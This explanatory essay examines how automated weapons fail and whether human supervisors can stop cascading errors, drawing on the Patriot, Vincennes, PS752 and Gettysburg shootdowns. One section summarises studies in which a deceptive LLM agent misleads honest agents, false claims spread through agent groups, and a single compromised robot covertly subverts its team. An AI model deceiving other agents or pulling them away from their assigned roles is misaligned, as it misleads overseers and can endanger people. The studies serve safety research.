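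Now suppose that every failure comes from one shared flaw. The average is still one failure per day, but all 1,000 weapons fail together on one day in 1,000, or about once every three years, and none fail on the other days. Even if only a tenth of each weapon's risk came from the shared flaw, the whole fleet would fail together about once every 27 years.

The failure rate per weapon alone does not distinguish these fleets. Testing more copies might not help either. If a flaw appears only at the date line, testing 1,000 aircraft elsewhere will not reveal it.

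Using different software in different weapons reduces the risk, but perhaps by less than expected. *Army of None* describes researchers who created images that looked like static or wavy lines to people, but that an image-recognition network confidently identified as real objects. Other networks misidentified the images in the same way. Objects altered to fool one drone-image detector also often fooled others. Two weapons may therefore make the same error even if their software comes from different suppliers.

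A shared flaw makes every weapon fail at once only if they all encounter the condition that triggers it before anyone can ground them. A flaw that appears only in snow will not affect weapons in a desert. The danger is greatest when many identical weapons go to the same place together, as in a swarm.

Scharre also draws too sharp a contrast between machines and people when he considers it extremely unlikely that thousands of people would make precisely the same mistake in the same way. Many people can make the same mistake if they all rely on the same data. Anyone who trusted the old database entry for Minab would have thought that the school was part of a military base. Differences between people help only if some of them have other information and can act on their doubts.

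### Are serious accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will sooner or later have serious accidents, however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, so their parts can affect each other in ways nobody expected. They are also tightly coupled, meaning one part's failure reaches the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Perrow called these accidents normal because the system's design makes them inevitable, even if they are rare.

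His best-known example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. The emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that showed it was closed. Another valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape, and its indicator light failed. All this happened within 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and more than two hours to find the open one.

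Scharre argues that keeping a person in the loop loosens the coupling in a weapon system, because each attack has to wait for a decision. UNIDIR adds that complex systems can contain feedback loops their operators do not know about. Even a small, simple drone can belong to a complex and tightly coupled network where this kind of accident can happen.

Modern weapons also contain a great deal of software. Scharre cites an estimate that rigorous testing can reduce errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at those rates it would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors, though many might be harmless. NASA's engineers removed every known error from the space shuttle's software, but this took enormous effort even though the software was only about 500,000 lines long.

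In 2016 a program called Mayhem won a Pentagon contest in which computers found and repaired software flaws without human help. Tools like this should reduce coding errors, but they may do less to prevent normal accidents, in which parts that work well separately interact badly.

Heavy use can also turn a small risk into frequent accidents. A Pentagon advisory board estimated that Patriot batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A weapon that wrongly attacks in only one of every 10,000 encounters with friendly forces would make 200 wrong attacks in two million encounters.

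Other researchers are more optimistic about what careful organisations can achieve. In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at the University of California, Berkeley began to study organisations that do dangerous work with few serious accidents, which they called high-reliability organisations. One example was the American aircraft carrier, where young crews launch and land jets on a short, crowded deck. The researchers found that the crews train constantly, check each other's work and treat small mistakes as warnings. Even a junior sailor can stop a landing when something looks wrong.

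The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, is another strong example. The navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. After losing the *Thresher* in 1963, it introduced strict checks on design, materials, construction and testing. Over the next 40 years it lost only one more submarine, the *Scorpion*, which was not SUBSAFE-certified.

SUBSAFE shows that an organisation can make a complex and dangerous machine much safer. Scharre accepts this, but he doubts that militaries could do the same for every autonomous weapon. The rest of the American military does not work like the submarine service, and Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents. A navy can inspect a few expensive submarines much more closely than an army can inspect thousands of cheap drones. High-reliability organisations also depend on experienced people who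 notice when something seems wrong, so an autonomous weapon may remove the people who would have prevented the accident.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of American nuclear weapons. He found a long series of near misses, even though nuclear forces should be a good case for the optimists. They have plenty of money, strict discipline and leaders who badly want to avoid an accident. Sagan argued that organisations often hide their mistakes or learn the wrong lessons from them, and that extra safety measures can create new dangers.

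During the Cold War, the US Air Force kept a bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule, a base in Greenland. If the base stopped communicating, the bomber's crew could check whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it. In January 1968, a bomber on this duty crashed near the base with four nuclear weapons on board. If one had caused a nuclear explosion, it could have looked like the Soviet attack the crew was supposed to watch for.

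Scharre adds later examples. In 1979 a training tape in an American warning computer made officers think that a Soviet attack had begun, until radars showed otherwise. In 2007 a crew flew a bomber between two American bases without knowing that it carried six nuclear weapons. Scharre worries that militaries might be even less careful with autonomous weapons than with nuclear ones, because autonomous weapons seem precise and much less dangerous.

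Still, none of these incidents caused a nuclear explosion. They show that safeguards fail more often than officials would like, but not that a catastrophe is inevitable. Perrow's claim also depends heavily on the length of time considered. Any accident that remains possible will probably happen eventually, but a government needs to know whether to expect it in five years or 5,000.

The theory is more useful as a warning against trusting estimates of risk. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any given flight at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. A military that trusts an estimate like the managers' might see little reason to limit how many weapons it launches at once.

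### How does an error spread through a network?

An error can also spread when one machine passes false information to others. For example, a drone might label an ambulance as a missile launcher and send the track to the rest of its group.

Whether such an error grows depends on how many units receive it and how likely each is to accept it. Suppose every unit with a false track sends it to 8 others, and each accepts it with probability 0.2. The first false track leads to 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 new ones on average. Each of those leads to another 1.6, and so on. After five steps, about 26 units on average have accepted the track, and after ten steps about 290.

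If the probability is 0.1, each false track leads to only 0.8 new ones, and the error dies out after reaching about five units on average. The tipping point, where each false track leads to one new one, is a probability of 0.125 here. Adding connections can undo the benefit of greater caution. If each unit sends the track to 16 others instead of eight, a probability of 0.1 again gives a growth factor of 1.6.

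Even at 1.6, about three in ten false tracks die out by chance. Several errors could therefore die out during exercises in a network that is still vulnerable to a large cascade.

This simplified calculation assumes that each message reaches a unit that has not yet received the track. In a real network, spread slows as fewer such units remain, but a unit might be more likely to accept a track that arrives from several others. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) uses a similar model for groups of AI agents, in which one agent's output has a set probability of leading another to treat a falsehood as true.

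Limiting connections does not stop the number of affected units from growing if each one can still infect more than one other. Stuxnet, malware that apparently targeted an Iranian nuclear facility, infected more than 100,000 computers even though each copy could spread by USB drive to only three others, according to *Army of None*.

Many recent experiments on how errors spread use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In *Containing Behavioral Cascades from Manipulated Claims in LLM-Powered Multi-Robot Systems*, Khalid and Min (2026) simulated a warehouse in which a language model directed between 3 and 12 robots. The model received a false report of obstacles that seemed to come from a safety authority. To study what happened after a successful deception, the researchers used only runs in which the model believed the report.

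If the system accepted the report, its planning software sent robots around obstacles that did not exist. The software also had to prevent collisions, so one robot's detour could force a second robot to change course, even if the nonexistent obstacles were nowhere near the second robot's route.

The researchers tried three simple ways of sending robots to inspect the obstacles and check the report. All three caused more extra travel than accepting the false report in all 12 conditions they compared. In the worst case, sending all three robots in a team to look caused about 23 times as much extra travel as accepting the report.

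The researchers' own method worked better. It sent a few robots to inspect the obstacles that mattered most, rerouted others only if they were about to reach one, and let the rest continue. This avoided at least 60% of the extra travel in 11 of the 12 conditions. It failed in the other condition, where false obstacles lay on every route and the team of three was too small to spare a robot to inspect them.

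Much more checking would be worthwhile for weapons than for the simulated robots, because a wrong attack may kill people, while a needless detour wastes only a little time. But checking might also work less well for weapons. The simulated robots always saw the truth when they got close enough, whereas a drone that checked a false track with the same faulty software that created it might confirm it.

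*When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) studied groups of AI agents in which each agent had only part of the evidence. Honest agents could work out the facts by combining what they knew. One deceptive agent with an important piece of evidence made the groups much less successful, and honest agents could keep passing on its false evidence even after it had left. Adding observers with no evidence of their own made the groups less likely to agree on the false answer, but left them uncertain rather than correct. Uncertainty would still be an improvement for autonomous weapons if it made them hold their fire.

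False claims can spread because agents mistake repetition for confirmation. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes how one agent's unsupported claim can seem more credible as others repeat it. Two sensors that share a corrupted feed likewise appear to confirm each other. Research cited in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that the pattern of connections between agents also affects whether a group amplifies or suppresses errors.

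In *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (2026), researchers took control of one robot in a team that used language models. That robot gradually drew the others away from their assigned roles until the whole team was compromised. This was hard to detect from the behaviour of individual robots, so a supervisor who watches machines individually may not notice the problem.

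Communication can also correct errors. *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (2025) describes methods that let a swarm agree on the best option even when only a slight majority of robots sense their surroundings correctly. But these methods do not help if most of the robots share the same flaw, because they will outvote the ones that are right.

Removing faulty robots has a similar weakness. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (2026) tested a system that lets a swarm expel members that seem faulty or malicious. In one simulation, a swarm of 12 kept receiving new robots, each with a 50% chance of being bad. The swarm expelled bad robots but also some good ones. If most of the drones in an armed swarm mistook a bus for a tank, they might expel the one that identified it correctly.

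These experiments did not involve weapons, and several used deliberate deception, which may spread more easily than an accidental error. But military networks could be more vulnerable in one respect. A language model can reject a message, while many military systems exchange tracks in fixed formats and may add them to their picture of the battlefield automatically. The probability of acceptance could be close to one, and a false track could reach every connected unit within seconds. The damage would depend on whether those units could fire at something they had not detected themselves.

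## What happened when highly automated weapons failed?

Air-defence crews have used highly automated weapons since the 1980s, and official investigators have examined several of their worst mistakes. Two of the best-documented cases are from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the American Patriot missile system shot down two friendly jets.

### How a Patriot battery fires

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a trailer where the crew watches the screens. Its computer sorts the objects it tracks into types, such as aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to approve each launch. In automatic mode, the battery fires at anything that meets its criteria unless someone stops it. Crews can use different modes for different threats, so a battery may need approval to shoot at an aircraft but not at a ballistic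 missile.

Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the Patriot missile system's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system meant to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, where the air is busier and tracks are easier to mistake. Hawley's early studies suggested that the Patriot's rules were too rigid for ambiguous cases, and when the army fielded the system in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. The army dropped that instruction in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for an operator to handle every step. Hawley thinks the army came home from the war overconfident. He urged caution in 1992, without success.

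The army then trained its Patriot officers mainly to fight ballistic missiles. Some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the sky had "atrophied", according to an army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. As the jet began its descent, a Patriot radar picked up an object coming towards the battery. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The main official account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

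The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that did not trigger a cockpit warning. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery had trouble getting them, possibly because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

The Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Its criteria covered many such missiles from around the world, and were so broad that a jet coming in to land could meet them. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq had.

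The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. *Army of None* describes a 22-year-old second lieutenant, fresh out of training, whose equipment was older than what she had trained on. The equipment could not connect to the battalion's network, so she asked other Patriot units by radio whether they saw a missile. None did, but their radars might have been in the wrong place to see one. According to FlightGlobal, the crew was monitoring up to 50 tracks at the time. The lieutenant approved the launch, and the Patriot missile killed both airmen.

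Nothing interrupted the sequence of errors. The track disappeared from the screen, just as it would have if the crew had destroyed a real missile, so the decision to fire seemed correct. The mistake emerged only after the Tornado's wingman landed without it.

The board of inquiry found that waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the army had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

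The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, an American group that promotes missile defence, cites the Tornado's descent as a factor, which it calls much steeper than a normal landing. But the British board found that the crew had followed the published speeds and heights for returning to the base. Those procedures did not allow for where the Patriot batteries were.

Scharre counts three safeguards that failed together: the computer's identification, the IFF and the human operator. He attributes the operator's failure to automation bias. The British findings point at least as much to a lack of information. The lieutenant looked for a second opinion, but nothing available to her could have shown that the track was a friendly aircraft. Her approval was a separate step, but it relied on the same data as the computer's classification.

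### The F/A-18

The next day an American F-16 fired at a Patriot battery, apparently mistaking it for an enemy one, and destroyed its radar without hurting the crew. The army then required a crew's approval before any shot at an anti-radiation missile. It also told crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that a battery could track targets but not fire until someone brought the launchers to ready. Batteries could stay in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, whose flight paths are very different from an aircraft's.

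There had been earlier signs of trouble with those tracks too. Riggs (2004) reports in *Blue On Blue* that his television crew was living with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait before the invasion when soldiers saw what seemed to be an incoming ballistic missile. An employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst in and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a navy F-18. According to an internal army report that Riggs cites, a battery in Jordan had also seen false missile tracks, but nobody had told units in Kuwait.

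On 2 April 2003, two navy F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier from central Iraq when a Patriot battery reported a ballistic missile heading towards it. There are two accounts of what the radar had detected.

Hawley and Scharre say that the track was false and came from neither a missile nor an aircraft. Interference between radars probably caused it. The army had placed its batteries in a line along the road to Baghdad instead of spreading them out, so their beams may have overlapped. One of the jets, flown by Lieutenant Nathan White, was answering IFF queries and appeared on the battery's radar as an aircraft.

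US Central Command concluded instead that crews had mistaken White's jet for a missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One battery reported the supposed missile to the command centre, which also designated the jet's path as a missile track. A second battery then made the same mistake and decided that it was the missile's target. These reports left everyone "increasingly confident" that they were all seeing the same missile.

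The disagreement may never be settled, because none of the battalion's data recorders was working, according to Riggs. If Central Command is right, this was a full cascade, in which each unit's error made the next one more believable. Riggs's army sources also said the battery's screen showed several batteries tracking the missile.

Hawley writes that the officer in charge at the battalion's command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the crews should prepare. But the battery was in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and only the standby setting had kept it from firing. It launched two missiles as soon as a launcher was ready. In Hawley and Scharre's version, the missiles flew to where the radar had placed the target, turned on their own seekers and found White's jet nearby. They hit it and killed him.

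In the Washington Post's account, the command centre ordered the launch itself, which would make this a simpler mistake. But if Hawley is right, the new safeguard helped cause the launch. The army had added the standby setting to give commanders a second look, but with the system also in automatic mode, an order to get ready had the effect of an order to fire. Sagan had warned that extra safety measures can create dangers of this kind.

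Other crews held their fire. About 100 miles to the south, a second Patriot battery saw the other F/A-18 reclassified from an unknown track to a ballistic missile, according to Riggs's sources. The battery had orders to launch, but it was further from the front and had more time, so its officers first checked the flight data, which would have shown whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. The battery that killed White had the same data but fired before anyone could look at it.

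The following day, that battery's radar showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The crew had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did not fire. Riggs's sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft. Because those sources were unnamed, this part of the story is less certain than the rest. If it is accurate, this was the closest any of these cases came to mass fratricide.

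### How a tiny chance becomes near certainty

The Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of those missiles hurt anyone in the coalition or caused any damage. They also shot down two friendly jets, so two of their 11 engagements, or 18%, were fratricides. *Army of None* gives 25% because it also counts the F-16 that attacked a battery, but the Patriot did not fire in that incident.

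The Patriot's record looks different when compared with the millions of possible encounters with friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), the Pentagon's advisory board, based that estimate on about 60 Patriot units and 41,000 coalition flights. If every unit could have detected every flight, there would have been 60 × 41,000 = 2.46 million encounters. The real number is unknown. The units were spread across several countries, so none detected every flight, but one flight might also have passed the same radar more than once. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* gives a lower count of 54 batteries, which would reduce the total to about 2.2 million.

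If each of two million encounters had a one-in-a-million chance of leading a battery to fire at a friendly aircraft, the chance of no such attack would be 0.999999 raised to the power of two million, or about 14%. The chance of at least one would be about 86%, and the chance of two or more would be about 59%.

The Patriot made nine correct attacks and two wrong ones, so 18% of its attacks were wrong. A weapon that was wrong in only one of every million encounters would, on average, match that record over two million encounters if it also correctly attacked nine enemy missiles. The share of wrong attacks can be this high when friendly flights vastly outnumber enemy missiles.

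To keep the chance of any wrong attack below 5% over the same campaign, the error rate would have to be below about one in 39 million. Testers would need about 117 million encounters without a failure to be 95% confident of that. They could only run that many in simulation, and a simulation will not include interference that nobody thought of.

These figures are rough because two accidents are too few to estimate an error rate precisely. The true rate could plausibly have been between one in eight million and one in 280,000. The calculation also treats every encounter as independent, although the 15 false missiles on one screen suggest that errors can come in clusters.

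The board recommended giving operators more control, because they had learned to trust a largely automatic system designed for heavy missile attacks. It also recommended better links between air-defence systems and a lasting fix for the encrypted IFF, which had performed badly in exercises for years. The board was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to repair it.

### Iran Air Flight 655

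In the Patriot cases, the crews mostly believed what their screens showed. On 3 July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes had correct data and still shot down an airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The ship carried Aegis, a system that combines radar tracks and helps the crew aim and fire missiles. Aegis tracked the Airbus accurately as it climbed towards Dubai, and the airliner's transponder was sending a civilian code.

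The crew nevertheless came to believe it was an Iranian F-14 fighter. One sailor reported a military IFF reply. The navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that his equipment was probably still querying the area around the runway, where a military aircraft may have answered. The airliner had left 27 minutes late, and a sailor who checked the timetable did not find the flight.

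People in the ship's control room then reported that the aircraft was descending towards them and speeding up, but the ship's recordings show that it was climbing the whole time. Fogarty's team concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to misread or distort the information they had. The displays made this mistake easier to make, because they gave altitude as a number and the crew had to work out whether it was rising or falling. A mix-up over track numbers may also have contributed. The system had changed the airliner's number, and its old one passed to a distant American aircraft that was descending.

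The captain, Will Rogers, had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. Someone in the control room suggested that it might be a commercial flight. The airliner could not receive the ship's radio warnings on a military frequency, and its pilots may not have realised that the other warnings were for them. Rogers approved the launch of two missiles, which destroyed the airliner. A nearby American frigate, USS Sides, had tracked the same aircraft, and its commander had judged it not to be a threat.

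Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from Aegis. People in the control room heard "F-14" and had no time to check where the identification came from. A person in the loop can therefore introduce an error that the machine did not make, and that error can spread by speech much as a false track spreads through a network.

### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

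On 8 January 2020 Iran fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq in retaliation for the killing of its general Qasem Soleimani. Iran's air defences were on alert for an American response, but the government left the country's airspace open to civilian flights. A few hours later, a unit of the Revolutionary Guards shot down a Ukrainian Boeing 737 that had just left Tehran for Kyiv, killing all 176 people on board.

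Iran's civil aviation investigators said in their final report in 2021 that the unit, which had a short-range missile system called the Tor, had recently moved and that its crew had not realigned the system to north. Every bearing it measured was therefore wrong by more than 100 degrees. The radar had detected a real aircraft, but the error made an airliner flying away from Tehran's airport appear to be approaching the city from the south-west.

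The operator took it for a hostile target. He tried to report it to his command centre, but the message did not get through. The investigators said the rules required him to wait for approval, but he fired anyway. He checked the result and saw the target continue on its path, so about 30 seconds later he fired a second missile.

The bad alignment cannot fully explain the mistake, because it would have changed the aircraft's apparent direction but not its altitude or speed, which were normal for an airliner after take-off. Several other flights had left the same airport safely that morning. A working link to the command centre might have let someone with a wider view compare the track with the list of departures.

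Iran, whose forces fired the missiles, denied responsibility for three days and is also the source of the detailed account of the misalignment. Canada, which lost many citizens and residents, had a team of experts review the evidence. They found no sign that Iran had planned the attack, but they strongly criticised its explanation and its decision to keep the airspace open. In 2021, an Ontario court ruled that the attack was intentional. An accident remains the more likely explanation, though the public evidence for the exact sequence of events is weaker than in the American cases.

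### USS Gettysburg

Shortly before midnight, Greenwich time, on 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg, an Aegis ship like the Vincennes, fired at two American F/A-18s in the Red Sea. It was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, whose jets had been attacking the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen that was launching drones and missiles at ships. The navy published its investigation a year later, and Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) gives a detailed account of it.

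The ship lacked some of the data that would have identified the jets. Its IFF had been faulty for weeks. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share tracks, had been unreliable and had failed for about three hours that evening. It was back by the time of the shooting, but the crew wrongly believed both systems were working properly.

The carrier had reassigned some of its returning jets to defend against incoming drones and missiles. People on the Gettysburg thought all the friendly aircraft had already landed. Two that were still in the air appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly", and at least one was mistaken for an anti-ship cruise missile. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) describes one of the jets as descending towards the carrier. The Tornado had also been descending to land.

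The captain decided to fire, and the ship launched two missiles. The crew of the first jet watched one turn towards them, ejected just before it hit, and survived. The other missile followed the second jet until the missile's motor burned out, and passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet.

After someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," the officer overseeing the battle for the carrier group took almost five minutes to give the order to hold fire. The Gettysburg had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. It mattered that the ship's weapon did not fire by itself, because one that kept up the pace of the first two shots for five minutes could have launched about ten missiles.

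Investigators found that the captain's decision was neither "reasonable" nor "prudent" given what he knew, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). The navy removed him from command in January 2025. The investigation also found wider failures. The cruiser and the carrier had spent nearly 60% of their time at sea apart, and officers had not sent that night's air-defence plan to every unit involved. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also blames a lack of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser, meaning the crew did not challenge the mistake strongly enough.

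Almost 20 years earlier, the Defense Science Board had complained about unreliable identification friend or foe (IFF) systems and poor links between air-defence systems. The board was describing different systems in a different service, but the same kinds of weakness left another crew unable to recognise its own side's aircraft.

### A drone boat in California

A much smaller accident happened during a US Navy test on 23 June 2025, as a support boat was towing an unmanned vessel out of Channel Islands Harbor in California. The vessel received what a navy spokesperson called an "inadvertent command" to start its engine, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. The unmanned vessel then accelerated past the support boat and capsized it. Rescuers pulled the captain out of the water, and he declined medical attention.

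The navy would not say whether the command came from a person or a technical fault. Reuters later reported that software failures and human error had both contributed, and that the vessel's systems had failed to communicate properly with separate software meant to control it. The same source blamed similar problems for another accident a few weeks later. While officials tried to fix the software on a stalled drone boat, a second boat hit it and flew over its deck.

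*AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) reports that the vessel in the first accident was out of human control for three minutes. That figure does not appear in the DefenseScoop or Reuters reports, and the navy's description suggests something closer to a sudden lurch. The vessel did not select a target or fire a weapon, so the accident provides little evidence about autonomous targeting. It is more relevant to the problem of connecting software from different companies.

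### What the shootings have in common

People took part in all of these shootings. They approved the launch at the Tornado and decided to fire in the Vincennes, Tehran and Gettysburg cases. Even the F/A-18 over Iraq would probably have survived if nobody had put the launchers in ready status. The cases are therefore better examples of people and machines compounding each other's errors than of machines acting alone. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, covers several of them in its chapter on the human operator's role in targeting.

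In each case the crew was also expecting an attack and had no reliable way to learn that the aircraft was harmless. This made silence from an IFF system or a dead radio link more dangerous than it would have been when no attack was expected. The danger remains. Kuwait's forces shot down three American F-15Es on 2 March 2026, according to Norsk Luftvern's *Blue-on-Blue Air Defence Coordination Challenges* (2026).

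None of these failures led to mass fratricide, but human judgement was not the only reason. The crew that hit the Tornado stopped firing because the missile they thought they were shooting at had disappeared, and they still thought they had done well. The clearest cases of people preventing further harm are the two Patriot crews that held their fire, but both accounts rely on Riggs's unnamed sources.

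These cases are also not a measure of how often automated weapons fail, because investigators look closely at disasters, while thousands of correct identifications and an unknown number of near misses leave little public record. The older systems followed fixed rules, and their failures may differ from those of a drone that recognises targets with a trained model. None of these accidents involved a large group of identical weapons that could all fire without approval. The closest case was the 15 false missiles on one Patriot screen, and the crew that ignored them had reason to doubt the display after a recent tragedy.

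## Can human supervisors stop a cascade in time?

The two Patriot crews that reportedly held their fire in 2003 had time to check or hesitate because their weapons would not fire without a command. A supervised autonomous weapon can attack without one, so its supervisor may have to stop an attack that has already begun.

### How long does it take to stop a weapon?

The table gives illustrative times for each step in stopping a weapon, for a supervisor who is watching closely and for one who is busy with other work.

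| Step | Watching closely | Busy with other work |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the error | 5 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Understand it | 8 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Decide to stop | 4 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Give the command | 2 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Command arrives | 1 second | 10 seconds |
| **Total** | **20 seconds** | **120 seconds** |

Suppose nothing looks wrong until the first mistaken attack. If the weapon attacks every 5 seconds, the attentive supervisor stops it after four wrong attacks and the busy one after 24. If it attacks every 30 seconds, the attentive supervisor stops it after one and the busy one after four. If it attacks every five minutes, both stop it after the first.

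One person may also supervise many weapons. Fifty drones that each attack once every five minutes together make one attack every six seconds. If they all share a flaw, they will make 20 wrong attacks in the two minutes before the busy supervisor's command arrives. Requiring approval for each attack would prevent this, but a single operator would then have only six seconds to consider each request.

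Real delays can be longer. In the Gettysburg case, almost five minutes passed before the order to hold fire. Someone had already announced the mistake by radio, so the later steps caused the entire delay.

Preventing the first wrong attack is harder, because the supervisor has to finish every step before the weapon hits, but it can be done. Scharre recounts an American attack on a Serbian radar in April 1999, during the Kosovo war. An officer in an F-15E was steering a bomb using the camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the bomb into an empty field. The decision took about nine seconds, but the officer was already watching that one weapon and had a live picture and the controls.

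Patriot crews can also abort a missile in flight. After a Patriot shot down an F/A-18 in 2003, an army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in charge at the battalion because he had not done so. Hawley thought the board was judging him unfairly with hindsight, since the crew believed they were shooting at a ballistic missile.

Supervisors can be slow to decide because stopping a defensive weapon is also dangerous. A ship's captain who suspects that the software has mistaken an airliner for a missile may also be facing real missiles. Hawley warns that crews who restrain an automated defence too much during a mass attack could be overwhelmed.

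### When is supervision only nominal?

A general who wanted to prevent more Patriot accidents asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, who led the army's research into the accidents, concluded that people are very poor at watching an automated system for long periods and stepping in at the right moment. They notice unusual events later than people who have been doing the work themselves, and take longer to regain control.

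A machine's reliability can make its errors harder for a supervisor to catch. Suppose a supervisor reviews 100 recommendations a day and one in 1,000 is wrong, which is one mistake every ten days on average. If a proper check takes five minutes, checking every recommendation would take more than eight hours a day. The supervisor could easily start approving recommendations after a glance.

Even highly trained people can struggle when a machine suddenly hands them control. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice caused inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot shut off. The pilots then put the aircraft into a stall, and a rapid series of warnings made it very hard for them to recognise what was happening.

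Hawley writes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is, in effect, fully automated. American rules called for "positive human control" of air defences, but he found that in practice this could mean little more than having someone in the seat. By 2017 the army was teaching Patriot crews to question the system's identifications, but it had not made their training much longer, and soldiers often moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Mistakes like those of 2003 still happened in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

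Hawley's conclusions come from over 35 years of work with air-defence systems and from earlier research on automation. They are strong evidence that supervision can fail in practice, but they do not show how often a well-trained crew would miss an error.

Training cannot make up for every limit in a weapon's design. Patriot's automatic mode gave operators few points at which they could influence an attack, other than by switching the mode off. Extra time also does not help a supervisor whose screen shows only a label for a target. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service.

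### What if the command cannot arrive?

The crew of a ship's gun can send it commands by cable, or walk over and disable it. A distant drone depends on a radio link, which an enemy can jam, and on software, which a hacker might corrupt. Radio is also unreliable under water. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what a weapon will do when it loses contact. Scharre describes three options:

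- **Fail-safe:** it attacks only targets that people have already approved. It may jam an attacker but cannot use lethal force to defend itself.
- **Fail-dangerous:** it attacks only approved targets, but may also use limited force in self-defence.
- **Fail-deadly:** it may attack new targets that nobody has approved.

If an enemy jammed the link to a fail-deadly weapon, the supervisor could no longer stop it, and it would keep attacking. The enemy might also spoof the weapon's satellite navigation, so the weapon could lose its supervisor and its accurate position at the same time. The Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia apparently had no link to a supervisor.

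A fail-safe weapon can still hit the wrong thing. If civilians move into an approved building after the link fails, for example, nobody can update the weapon. Its advantage is that it does not add targets on its own.

Scharre suspects that the risk of losing contact is a weaker argument for full autonomy than it may seem. Capable militaries can use links that resist jamming, though these have a shorter range and carry less data. A person in a crewed aircraft further back could then approve targets for drones ahead. This arrangement seems less realistic for an army that launches hundreds of cheap drones.

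Some militaries might consider cutting a weapon's communications link to keep hackers out. Scharre calls this a strange choice. It would block one route of attack, but malware could still reach the weapon during maintenance, and the operators could not regain control.

### Do people trust machines too much?

The American army's Patriot system and the navy's Aegis allow a rough comparison, because they have similar automatic functions. Both can identify aircraft, rank threats and, if their crews allow it, fire without further approval. CSET found that the two services used them very differently.

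Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and training emphasised rote drills. On Aegis ships, several sailors helped identify an aircraft, and could do so by hand even when the system was in an automatic mode. A 1991 navy training manual warned that the identification equipment might be faulty.

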